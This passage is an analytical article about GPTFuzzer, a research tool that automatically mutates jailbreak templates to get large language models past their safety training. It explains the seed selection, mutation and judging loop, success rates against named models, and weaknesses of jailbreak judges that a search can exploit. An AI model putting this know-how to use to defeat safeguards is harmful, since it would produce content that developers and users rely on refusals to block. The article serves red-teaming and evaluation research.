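# GPTFuzzer: generating jailbreak templates for red teaming by fuzzing

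## Jailbreak templates, fuzzing and the origin of GPTFuzzer

GPTFuzzer is a program that searches for texts that get past the safety training of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jiahao Yu, Xingwei Lin, Zheng Yu and Xinyu Xing presented it in September 2023 as a tool for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with its makers' interests in mind. GPTFuzzer's procedure comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software with large numbers of varied inputs. The program starts from texts that people wrote to defeat safety training, has a language model rewrite them, tries the results on a target model and keeps the ones that work.

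### Safety training and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of internet text, some of it objectionable, and after this stage the model will readily produce objectionable text. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its replies, until it declines requests such as those for help with a crime. This second stage changes which requests the model answers but leaves most of what it has learned in place. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe it as an after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content. They add that it works at least on the surface, since public chatbots refuse plainly inappropriate requests when users make them directly.

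A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give such content anyway. By 2023 people were writing jailbreaks by hand and sharing them on forums and on a website called Jailbreak Chat. Many of these are jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for a question. A template is typically a story, a conversation or the description of a scene. The tester fills the slot with a question that the model would refuse if asked alone, and sends the combined text, called the jailbreak prompt, to the model.

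The distinction matters for measurement because a prompt that works shows that one question got through, while a template that works on most of a hundred questions points to a weakness in how the model handles that whole framing. Anybody can also reuse the template on the next question. Papers use the terms loosely, though. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for instance, calls the template itself the jailbreak prompt.

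### The argument against testing by hand

*GPTFuzzer* uses two versions of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, as its motivating example. The March 2023 version refused a question about a crime when it was asked alone, but answered it inside a well-known hand-written template. The June version refused the same prompt. In the September 2023 preprint, adding some text to the template made it work on the June version too. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, the conference version of the same work, show only the original template's failure on the June version.

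GPTFuzzer's method is plausible if a small edit can make a jailbreak template that has stopped working effective again. In that case, trying variations on old templates is a good way to find new ones, and a program can automate the search.

This failure supports Yu and colleagues' argument that writing templates by hand, then one of the most common ways for red teams to test a model's limits, cannot keep pace with model updates. Each upgrade can make existing templates ineffective, and testers then need skilled people to write new ones before they can judge the upgraded model. When an old template fails, testers also cannot tell from their old collection whether the model has become more robust in general or its developers have trained it against that particular text.

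Templates often stopped working on newer versions of a model. The *GPTFuzzer* preprint tested 77 hand-written templates on two versions of GPT-3.5. For an average question, about 52 of them worked on the March version and about 22 on the June version. *FuzzLLM* (2023), by Dongyu Yao and colleagues, reports that most of the prompts on Jailbreak Chat failed against ChatGPT's version of 20 July. Deng and colleagues also found that existing templates worked only on OpenAI's chatbots and failed on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

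The preprint's results weaken the argument somewhat. For each of the 100 test questions, at least one of the old templates still worked on the June version. The templates had become much less effective, but a tester who only wanted to know whether the new version could be broken could have found out without writing new ones. The argument is stronger for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, on which 47 of the 77 templates failed with every question.

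Researchers complained about cost before 2023 and still do. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, objected that hand-written tests are expensive, which limits their number and variety. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe manual red teaming as slow, costly and hard to scale.

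### Fuzzing, from UNIX to AFL

Software testers had long used fuzzing to produce test cases in bulk with little effort. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on the technique, programmers knew as early as the 1950s, in the punch-card era, that random input was good at exposing faults. The name dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and two colleagues tested the standard UNIX utilities by feeding them random characters, which they called "fuzz".

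Purely random input has an obvious limit. Most programs check what they receive and reject nonsense at once, so the code behind the check never runs. American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, a free tool that Michał Zalewski released in 2013, gets round this by learning from its own attempts, and it has found hundreds of significant bugs in widely used software. It is also the model for GPTFuzzer. Yu and colleagues describe fuzzing of this kind in four steps:

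1. *Initial seeds.* The tester supplies some starting inputs, random or carefully chosen. For an image viewer these might be a few ordinary image files. They form the seed pool.
2. *Selection.* The fuzzer picks a seed from the pool. It can do so at random or in turn; AFL gives priority to seeds according to their code coverage, the record of which parts of the program an input causes to run.
3. *Mutation.* The fuzzer alters the seed to make a new input. AFL's Havoc routine does this with a series of random changes.
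4. *Execution.* The fuzzer runs the program on the new input and watches for crashes and other unexpected behaviour. An input that crashes nothing but reaches code that no earlier input reached goes into the pool, and the cycle starts again from the second step.

The last rule makes the search powerful because an input that gets a little further into the program becomes the starting point for inputs that may get further still.

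### What a language model does not offer a fuzzer

Yu and colleagues keep the four steps but cannot use either of AFL's signals, crashes and code coverage. A language model that gives a harmful answer does not crash, because the software has run correctly. Code coverage does not help because the program that runs the model performs much the same calculations for any prompt, so a refusal and a harmful answer would leave nearly the same trace. Testers of a commercial model could not collect such a trace anyway, because they have only black-box access, which means they see the inputs and outputs but not the weights (the numbers set by training) or the code.

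The only signal left is the text of the reply, so GPTFuzzer needs a way to decide whether each reply is a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, the judgment model, to do this. Its verdict is a weaker signal than a crash, because whether a reply is harmful can be a matter of opinion, while whether a program has crashed is not. Yu and colleagues concede that the classifier's mistakes can send the search in the wrong direction. AFL can also reward an input for reaching new code, whereas a template whose only reply is a refusal scores zero, however close it came to working. GPTFuzzer reduces this problem by trying a template on many questions at once and scoring it by the share that succeed.

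GPTFuzzer also changes how mutation works, using a second language model to rewrite the templates. Random changes to the bytes of an image file often leave something that a program will still open, but the same approach would turn an English paragraph into gibberish, which is unlikely to persuade a model of anything. GPTFuzzer also selects its seeds by a rule that keeps the search from reusing only the same few templates.

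### Other automated attacks of the time

GPTFuzzer was one of several attempts to automate red teaming. In another, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They used a classifier to flag offensive replies and found tens of thousands. They sent the questions without templates and presented the method as a complement to manual testing.

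In July 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which attaches a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a question and repeatedly swaps tokens in the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It chooses promising swaps using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. The search therefore needs access to the model's weights, but strings found on open models also worked on some commercial ones.

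Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, which appeared in October 2023, a few weeks after GPTFuzzer. In PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after each failed attempt, using the target's reply and a score. This often produced a jailbreak in fewer than twenty queries. Each run of PAIR searches for a prompt that works for a single request, whereas GPTFuzzer searches for templates that can be used with any question.

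GPTFuzzer's experiments test only a reduced form of Masterkey, the system of Deng and colleagues, so a poor score there is weak evidence about the full method. In the preprint's comparison, ChatGPT rewrote the best hand-written template five times, following an instruction taken from the Masterkey work, without using feedback from attack results. The full method trains a model on a collection of jailbreak prompts and then rewards it for getting past the defences of several chatbots.

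Yu and colleagues sort this field into direct testing with harmful questions, fixed strategies such as role-play or disguise, and optimisation, which refines prompts step by step. They place their own method under optimisation and stress that, unlike GCG, it needs only black-box access. They put PAIR among the fixed strategies that distract a model over several conversation turns. This is odd because PAIR sends the target each prompt in a new conversation and does the refining on the attacker's side.

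*FuzzLLM*, which came out in the same month as GPTFuzzer, also uses templates and fuzzing in a black-box setting. It fills the slots of hand-designed templates with constraints and forbidden questions to produce thousands of prompts, then tests a sample of them. It does not use the results to generate further prompts, so it lacks the feedback loop that GPTFuzzer takes from AFL. More recently, *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies fuzzing to chat templates, the formatting that wraps a conversation before it reaches the model, rather than to jailbreak templates.

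### Two versions of the paper

The work has two versions, whose numbers are not interchangeable. The preprint of September 2023 introduced the name GPTFuzzer. The second version appeared in August 2024 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. It has the same four authors, three listed at Northwestern University and one, Xingwei Lin, at the Chinese company Ant Group, which supported the research. It renames the system LLM-Fuzzer and calls the judgment model the "oracle". The public code kept the old name, and later papers such as *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) cite the two versions separately.

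Yu and colleagues also reran the experiments on newer models and under stricter conditions. The most important change was to the test questions. In the preprint, hand-written templates could already get ChatGPT to answer all 100 questions, which left little room for improvement on that model. For the 2024 paper, they chose 100 questions on which all 77 of their starting templates failed, both on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so any success on those two models came from the fuzzing. They also ran each experiment five times and reported the spread, instead of the single figures given in the preprint.

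### Disclosure and release

People other than a model's makers can also use GPTFuzzer to find jailbreaks. The researchers released the code and the judgment model publicly but offered the generated templates only for research, to people with a verified academic email address. They told the companies behind the commercial models about their findings before publication. They also consulted their university's ethics board, which replied that a study without human subjects did not need its approval.

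Such precautions were usual at the time. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and Deng and colleagues withheld their full set of jailbreaks until the companies had dealt with the problems. GPTFuzzer's precautions offer little protection, since anyone can generate new templates by running the public code against a model. Withholding data can also hinder defenders. *FuzzLLM* criticizes earlier researchers for not fully releasing their test data, which left developers able to defend against individual prompts and their close variants but not against whole classes of attack.

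The authors justify publication by arguing that developers need such a tool to assess and strengthen their models, and that this requires full transparency. In the preprint, they add that the techniques are straightforward, that earlier papers had hinted at them, and that any determined team could have built something similar. They also claim that the additional harm is minimal because the hand-written templates already in circulation work so well. The 2024 paper's discussion of ethics omits this last argument, which would have been hard to reconcile with the new experiments. Those begin with 100 questions on which none of the hand-written templates worked.

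## How GPTFuzzer selects, varies and judges templates

GPTFuzzer runs in a loop. When the tester wants templates that work on many questions, one pass has five steps:

1. The program picks a template from the seed pool.
2. ChatGPT rewrites it with one of five mutation operators, which the program chooses at random.
3. The program puts each of 100 test questions into the new template's slot and sends the 100 prompts to the target model.
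4. The judgment model marks each reply 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a refusal. The template's reward is the share of 1s.
5. A template with a reward above zero joins the pool, and the program discards the others. In both cases it updates its record of how well the chosen seed has done.

The loop ends when the query budget runs out. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) allowed 50,000 queries for a run of this kind, enough for 500 new templates. The program can also work on a single question, in which case each pass uses one query and the run stops at the first success.

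### The seeds

The 77 hand-written templates in the starting pool come from an earlier academic collection. Yu and colleagues included only templates that could take any question without further editing, which ruled out those that need someone to split the question into parts by hand. Each template also had to work in a single message. In some originals, the model first had to confirm that it understood its role, and the question came only in the next turn. The researchers merged these into one message so that every prompt uses exactly one query.

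### Choosing the next seed

Some templates work far better than others on a given model, so with only 500 tries it matters which ones the program varies. The two simplest rules ignore this. One picks a seed at random, and the other, round-robin, takes each in turn. A third rule, the upper confidence bound or UCB, is a standard way of dividing tries between options of unknown value. It gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

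score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has picked it, and N is the total number of passes. The first term favours seeds that have earned high rewards, and the second favours seeds the program has rarely picked. The constant c sets the balance between them.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 22. A seed that has averaged 0.6 over 20 picks scores about 1.14, while a seed that has averaged 0.2 over a single pick scores about 1.96. The rule therefore picks the weaker seed, because one try is little evidence. If that seed keeps averaging 0.2, the rule picks it six times in a row before returning to the stronger one.

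UCB thus gives neglected seeds a chance, but Yu and colleagues report that most new templates still come from a few ancestors. The formula suggests this happens because new templates have n = 0, which gives them the largest possible second term, and most of them descend from seeds that already work well. Much of the bonus for untried templates therefore goes to the same few families.

GPTFuzzer's own rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates as a tree. The 77 seeds branch off an empty root, and each template that the program keeps hangs below the one it came from. A pass starts at the root and moves down, at each step taking the branch with the highest score. The formula is the same, except that N now counts visits to the parent node. (The 2024 paper prints it without c and without the "+ 1". That version makes the same choice in the example above, but it divides by zero for a template with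 no visits.)

In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, the walk always continues to a leaf, a template with no descendants yet. A good template would therefore no longer be selected once it had a descendant, and the search could keep extending a single line of descendants. MCTS-Explore makes two changes to prevent this.

The first is a probability p that the walk stops early at any node it reaches. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.1. A walk toward a leaf three steps below the root therefore stops at the first template 10% of the time, stops at the second 9% of the time, and reaches the leaf the other 81% of the time.

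The second change reduces the reward for long paths. When a new template has any success at all, every node on the path that led to it receives this credit:

credited reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

The 2024 paper sets α to 0.1 and β to 0.2, and the path length counts the root. On a path of three nodes, a template that works on 90 of the 100 questions has a reward of 0.9 and gets a credit of 0.6. A template that works on one question has a reward of 0.01. The penalty would take that below zero, so the template gets the minimum credit of 0.2. A template that fails on every question gets no credit, and the visit lowers the average of each node on the path.

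These settings steer the search away from deep branches, but they also discard information about how well a template works. On a path of three nodes, a template that works on one question gets the same credit as one that works on 50. On a path of eight or more nodes, even a template that works on every question gets only 0.2.

### Rewriting the template

The five mutation operators are instructions to ChatGPT:

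- *Generate* produces a template in a similar style with a different story or scene.
- *Crossover* blends two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds new text at the beginning, because the model often failed to follow instructions to insert text further in.
- *Shorten* condenses the template, which helps when a prompt might exceed the target's length limit.
- *Rephrase* changes the wording and sentence structure but keeps the meaning.

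The Generate and Crossover operators are meant to add variety to the pool, and the other three adjust templates already in it. The researchers ran ChatGPT at a temperature of 1.0, so it samples its words instead of always choosing the most likely one. The same operator can therefore turn the same seed into many different templates.

All five operators start from existing texts, which limits what the search can find. According to the preprint, the new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones, and GPTFuzzer has difficulty discovering new kinds of attack. The operators also leave the question unchanged, so a filter for suspicious words in the question could still block the prompt.

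### Deciding what counts as a jailbreak

Yu and colleagues sort replies into four classes. In a *full refusal*, the model declines outright. In a *partial refusal*, it adopts the role or tone that the template asks for but withholds the forbidden content. In *partial compliance*, it supplies the content with warnings, and in *full compliance*, without them. The last two count as jailbreaks because a warning does not remove the harmful material.

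A search can produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to check against these definitions while it runs. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions are easy to score automatically, but they restrict what a tester can ask. The researchers therefore built the judgment model from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model small enough to run locally. They put 100 questions into each of the 77 templates, sent the prompts to ChatGPT and labelled the 7,700 replies by hand. The work took the four of them about three days, and they discussed and voted on the ambiguous cases. They trained the model on 80% of the replies and kept the other 1,540, the replies to 20 of the questions, to test it against four alternatives.

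| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks caught | Refusals wrongly flagged | Time for 1,540 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 96.16% | 94.12% | 2.71% | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 92.01% | 92.47% | 8.24% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.79% | 87.78% | 12.26% | 9 minutes 15 seconds |
| Keyword rules | 71.03% | 34.31% | 8.84% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.59% | 12.66% | 3.31% | 4 minutes 21 seconds |

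These figures imply that about 35% of the test replies were jailbreaks, so a judge that labelled every reply a refusal would have been right about 65% of the time. The moderation service, which checks text against OpenAI's usage policies, was only slightly more accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that it misses replies that give harmful advice in neutral language.

The comparison with the other judges somewhat favours the classifier, which was trained on more than 6,000 examples labelled by the same people who labelled the test, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT were given written instructions. The keyword rules treated a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list, which included "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello". A reply that gave the forbidden content and added that it was illegal would therefore have counted as a refusal.

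### How far the validation reaches

Keeping the test questions out of the training data was sensible, because it shows that the classifier can handle questions it has not seen. But the training and test sets use the same 77 templates, and every reply came from ChatGPT. The validation therefore did not measure the classifier's accuracy during fuzzing, when it judges replies to new templates, often from other models.

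An error rate of 2.71% can matter when each template receives 100 verdicts and one success is enough to keep it. If the errors were independent, a template that drew 100 refusals would still have about a 94% chance of at least one false success. The path that led to it would then receive the minimum credit β of 0.2, as much as a three-node path receives for a template that really works on half the questions.

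The preprint's results show that this calculation is too pessimistic for at least one target. In one experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the fuzzer had 500 queries for each of 46 questions and stopped as soon as the classifier reported a jailbreak. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 2.71% of refusals, a question would have had about one chance in a million of getting 500 refusals without a false alarm. Yet 25 of the 46 questions used all 500 queries without a reported jailbreak. The classifier must have made far fewer false alarms on that model's refusals than on ChatGPT's.

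The classifier's errors probably cluster in certain kinds of reply, since Yu and colleagues report that it mostly misclassifies replies that people also find hard to judge. If a template gets the target to play a role while withholding the requested content, the classifier may make the same mistake on many questions. The template would then earn a high reward, and GPTFuzzer would produce more like it.

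### How much success rates depend on the judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same attack can score near 100% or near zero depending on how its results are judged. The study ran eight attacks, not including GPTFuzzer, on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Averaged over all attacks and models, the ASR was 68.3% under keyword matching, 20.0% under a trained classifier and 26.8% under a language model following a detailed scoring guide. The widest gap came from an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under the scoring guide. When the researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

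Keyword matching greatly overstated success in that study but missed two thirds of the jailbreaks in GPTFuzzer's validation. The direction of the error depends on the list of phrases and on the replies. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used was no more consistent. It gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, and it gave 0% to an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, which scored 37.3% under the scoring guide. The second result matters more for GPTFuzzer because many of its templates also rely on fiction.

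Changing the judge can also reverse which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Several studies have compared judges with human labels to find out which judges are right when they disagree. They measure precision, the share of reported jailbreaks that people confirm, and recall, the share of real jailbreaks that the judge finds. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 labelled replies from *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for automated red teaming. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it found almost all the real jailbreaks, but about one in six of those it reported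 were false. Three general-purpose language models mostly had higher precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found a similar spread on another set of human labels. Language models with a simple judging prompt scored between 0.07 and 0.58 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

These results support Yu and colleagues' decision to train a classifier instead of prompting a general model, but they do not show that this classifier is accurate. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that RoBERTa classifiers such as GPTFuzzer's depend on their training data and struggle with the variety of replies that different attacks produce. They did not test GPTFuzzer's classifier, but they tested eight other judges on 330 replies that included no obvious refusals, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Only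 73 of the replies were real jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "no" would have scored 78%, better than four of the eight.

Some judges are better than GPTFuzzer's classifier. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same 330 replies and on a second set of 400. The best, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the reply answers them. It reached 95.2% accuracy on the first set and 92.3% on the second, with false positive rates of 3.9% and 5.8%. GPTFuzzer's classifier had a lower false positive rate, 2.71%, but the 330 replies contain no plain refusals, which are the easiest to judge.

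The results of even a good scoring method depend on the model that applies it. StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is, scored 81% on the 330 replies when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, and 93% when Mu ran it with a different model. Two accurate judges could also disagree about the same reply because they define success differently. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the original question, whereas GPTFuzzer also counts partial compliance.

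The 2026 study closest to GPTFuzzer's situation, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on attacks, target models and topics that differed from those used to validate them. Using 6,642 human labels, it found that the judges' accuracy often fell to near chance. The labels cover only replies that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so they include few plain refusals, and the error rate would be lower on an ordinary mix of replies. But ambiguous replies like these are also the most likely to mislead a fuzzer.

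The same study warns that a search can unintentionally exploit its judge's errors. An attack that samples thousands of replies will eventually collect some false positives, and an attack that uses the judge's verdicts as feedback may learn to produce texts that the judge misclassifies. GPTFuzzer makes many attempts and uses the verdicts as feedback. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scoring the final results, where possible, with a different judge from the one that guided the attack. In GPTFuzzer's fuzzing runs, the same classifier guided the search and scored the results, so any template that systematically caused misclassifications in its favor would have gained an advantage in the search and a higher ASR in the results.

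## What the authors' experiments found

Newer models have replaced all those that Yu and colleagues attacked in 2023 and 2024, so the success rates can't be used as estimates for current systems. The experiments can still help show how much the search improved on the hand-written templates and which parts of the method were responsible.

### The 2023 round

Yu and colleagues first measured the hand-written templates without fuzzing. The best single template had an ASR of 99% on ChatGPT and on Vicuna-7B, a small open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template reached only 20%, and the best five together reached 47%. Fuzzing could hardly improve on 99%, so most experiments used Llama-2.

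In one experiment, the fuzzer had up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions that had resisted every hand-written template on Llama-2. In another, it had 50,000 queries to search for templates that worked across all 100 questions. The researchers ran each experiment once with each of four sets of seeds:

| Seeds | Resistant questions jailbroken | Average queries per question | Top-1 ASR, all questions | Top-5 ASR, all questions |
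|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

The choice of seeds made a large difference on the resistant questions. Even so, seeds that had never worked on Llama-2 led to successful templates for 21 of these questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the seeds were too weak on their own, or that Meta had trained the model against those specific templates. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

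Seeds mattered much less in the search across all 100 questions, which the researchers attribute to its larger budget. But that budget covers only 500 templates, the same maximum the fuzzer could try on each resistant question. The difference in feedback is a likelier explanation. A search on a single question has no information about which seeds to favour until its first success, whereas a template tested on 100 questions of varying difficulty can succeed on a few of the easier ones, and the search can build on that.

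According to the preprint's abstract, GPTFuzzer achieves success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even with poor seeds. The Llama-2 figure is a top-5 rate, meaning a question counts as jailbroken if any of five templates works. The best single template from the same run worked on 53% of the questions.

The researchers also tested the other two models using only the seeds that had failed on them. Three templates had failed on ChatGPT, and from these the fuzzer produced one that worked on all 100 questions. Only one had failed on Vicuna-7B, and the search from that seed reached a top-1 ASR of about 40% and a top-5 ASR of just over 65%. Vicuna was the easiest of the three models to jailbreak with hand-written templates, so the poor result is probably due more to the single seed than to any resistance in the model.

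### The 2024 round

On the 100 questions that had defeated every seed, Yu and colleagues report these averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Measure | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Questions jailbroken, up to 500 queries each | 96.85 ± 1.85 | 90.00 ± 1.41 |
| Average queries per question | 225 ± 39 | 345 ± 46 |
| Top-1 ASR after 50,000 queries | 89.20 ± 0.74% | 57.82 ± 2.99% |
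| Top-5 ASR after 50,000 queries | 93.14 ± 1.47% | 85.02 ± 3.57% |

Finding a successful template for one question cost about five cents in API fees on GPT-3.5 and six on Llama-2. These results support the original argument for automation. The 77 templates had lost much of their effect on GPT-3.5 by June 2023. They still worked as seeds against a version released half a year later, on questions where none of them worked directly.

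Some of the averages do not fit the described design. With 100 questions, each run's ASR is a whole percentage, so the average of five runs must be a multiple of 0.2. The averages of 57.82%, 85.02%, 93.14% and 96.85 questions are not. Missing replies or a different number of runs could explain this, but the paper gives no explanation. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result, but it is a reason for caution about differences of a few points.

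The starting point of 0% also needs care, because it results from how the researchers chose the questions. If a model samples its replies, a prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. A useful control would have been to send the old prompts again, up to 500 times per question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply judged successful. But many of those requests were mild, and repetition achieves nothing when a model's output is deterministic, as it was in the preprint's test of the hand-written templates. The objection applies mainly to the experiment with 500 attempts per question and cannot explain a top-1 ASR of 89%, for which one template had a single attempt at each question.

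### Transfer to other models

In 2023, Yu and colleagues fuzzed ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together to find templates that would work more widely. They added a template to the pool only if it succeeded at least once on each model. Testing each template now took 300 queries, so the 80,000-query budget allowed fewer than 270 templates. They then tried the best five on 100 new questions and on models the fuzzer had never queried.

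The top-5 ASR was 95% or 96% on Google's PaLM 2 (the preprint gives both figures), about 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2, about 80% on Llama-2-70B, the largest model in that family, and just over 60% on Bard and GPT-4. These results are better evidence of general weaknesses than those on the original questions, because the templates were tested on questions that weren't used to choose them. However, the new questions came from the same two collections, so they were probably similar to the original ones. The examples in the preprint range from serious crimes to a childish prank, and all count equally toward the success rate.

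The 2024 version of the experiment used 150,000 queries, enough for 500 templates, and tested 12 other models. According to Yu and colleagues, the top-5 ASR exceeded 80% on seven of them, including Llama-2-70B, PaLM 2 and Claude 1.2, but not Claude 2.0 or GPT-4. The best single template had an ASR above 40% on eight models.

Google's Gemini 1.0, then very recent, resisted the templates best. The researchers suggest that Google had red-teamed it extensively, but they have no direct evidence. They also never fuzzed Gemini itself. They only showed that templates found on three other models worked poorly on it, and fuzzing Gemini directly might have done much better.

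### The comparison with GCG

GPTFuzzer clearly outperformed GCG in both rounds of transfer tests, but the two methods had been run on different models beforehand. In the 2024 paper, GPTFuzzer searched for templates on GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, with 50,000 queries to each, while GCG optimised its strings on only Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. This meant that only GPTFuzzer had already used a Llama-2 model when the researchers tested both methods on the larger Llama-2 models.

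GCG cannot run on GPT-3.5, whose weights are secret, but it could have run on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues ran it on that model, optimising one string on 25 requests, and the string worked on 84% of 100 held-out requests. That figure is not directly comparable with GPTFuzzer's 58%, because the requests and the judging differed, but it suggests that GCG did poorly on the Llama-2 family partly because it was run on Vicuna instead.

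The search budgets of GCG and GPTFuzzer are hard to compare. With the settings that Yu and colleagues used, GCG tries 512 candidate strings in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 per run, and they ran it five times. This took considerable computation, all of it on local copies of Vicuna. GPTFuzzer sent fewer prompts but got feedback from a more varied set of models, one of them commercial.

GPTFuzzer also chose its entries by a better method. It could pick the best five of about 500 templates by their measured success on three models. GCG had only five strings, and the researchers chose its top-1 entry by lowest loss, which measures how unlikely the source model finds the desired opening words. Zou and colleagues had found that loss did not reliably predict transfer to other models. In one of their runs, loss fell throughout, while success on other models rose during the first half and then declined.

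GCG's published transfer results offer a rough check on the head-to-head tests. Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of 87% on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM 2, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2, counting a request as successful if any of several strings worked. GPTFuzzer's top-5 figures from 2023 are higher on all four models. Differences in requests and model versions might explain the gap on GPT-4, but are unlikely to explain the gap on Claude 2, where GPTFuzzer's figure was about 90%. GPTFuzzer therefore probably did transfer better than GCG, though the head-to-head tests do not fairly measure how much better.

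In the 2023 experiments on commercial models, the five best hand-written templates came second to GPTFuzzer, ahead of GCG. The 2024 comparison leaves out these five templates, although its Masterkey baseline consists of rewritten versions of popular hand-written ones.

### Which parts of the method matter

In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. The 2024 paper reports these results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

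| Version | Top-1 ASR | Points below the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPTFuzzer | 57.82% | – |
| Without Rephrase | 55.64% | 2.18 |
| Without Shorten | 55.32% | 2.50 |
| Without Generate | 54.37% | 3.45 |
| UCB selection | 53.84% | 3.98 |
| Without Crossover | 52.37% | 5.45 |
| Without Expand | 51.42% | 6.40 |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search | 50.18% | 7.64 |
| Random selection | 34.32% | 23.50 |
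| Round-robin selection | 29.15% | 28.67 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from this that their design is the best of the options, but the table supports only part of that conclusion. It gives no standard deviations for the variants, but the full method's was 2.99 points. If each variant varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 2.99 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points. The difference would have to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

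By that standard, the full method is clearly better than random and round-robin selection. The drops from using ordinary tree search and from removing Expand or Crossover also meet the standard. With nine comparisons, however, one may meet it by chance, and correcting for this would raise the threshold to about 7 points. Of those three drops, only the one from ordinary tree search would still exceed it. The gaps for UCB, Generate, Shorten and Rephrase are too small to be reliable. Every variant scored below the full method, but all nine were compared with the same full-method runs, so if those runs were lucky, every variant would look worse than it is.

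The weak result against UCB matters because MCTS-Explore is the paper's main algorithmic contribution. MCTS-Explore led by 4 points in the 2024 paper and by 5 points in the 2023 paper's single runs. Leading both times suggests a small real advantage, but UCB delivers most of the benefit. The exact settings of MCTS-Explore also seem to matter little, since performance stayed fairly stable when the researchers raised the path penalty α from 0.1 to 0.5, moved the minimum credit β between 0 and 0.5, or let the walk stop early up to 30% of the time. MCTS-Explore was also meant to increase diversity. Both papers include drawings of the search trees, but neither measures how much the resulting templates differ.

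In the 2023 ablation, Yu and colleagues allowed only one mutation operator at a time. Crossover alone reached a top-1 ASR of 47%, Expand 39%, Generate 37%, Rephrase 32% and Shorten 23%, compared with 60% for all five together. Combining operators therefore helped, but the 2024 results indicate that the method still works when any one of them is removed. Crossover and Expand were the most effective operators in both rounds. The researchers suggest that safety-trained models may be more vulnerable to longer templates, but they did not test this separately.

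Five runs are few for establishing differences of this size. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 papers on software fuzzing and recommended ideally using ten or more runs and a statistical test. Of those papers, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, so GPTFuzzer does better than most of them by reporting standard deviations for its main results. Even ten runs may be too few when results are close. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), a comparison of software fuzzers, two fuzzers clearly beat a third after ten runs but were level with it after 30.

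### Limits of the design

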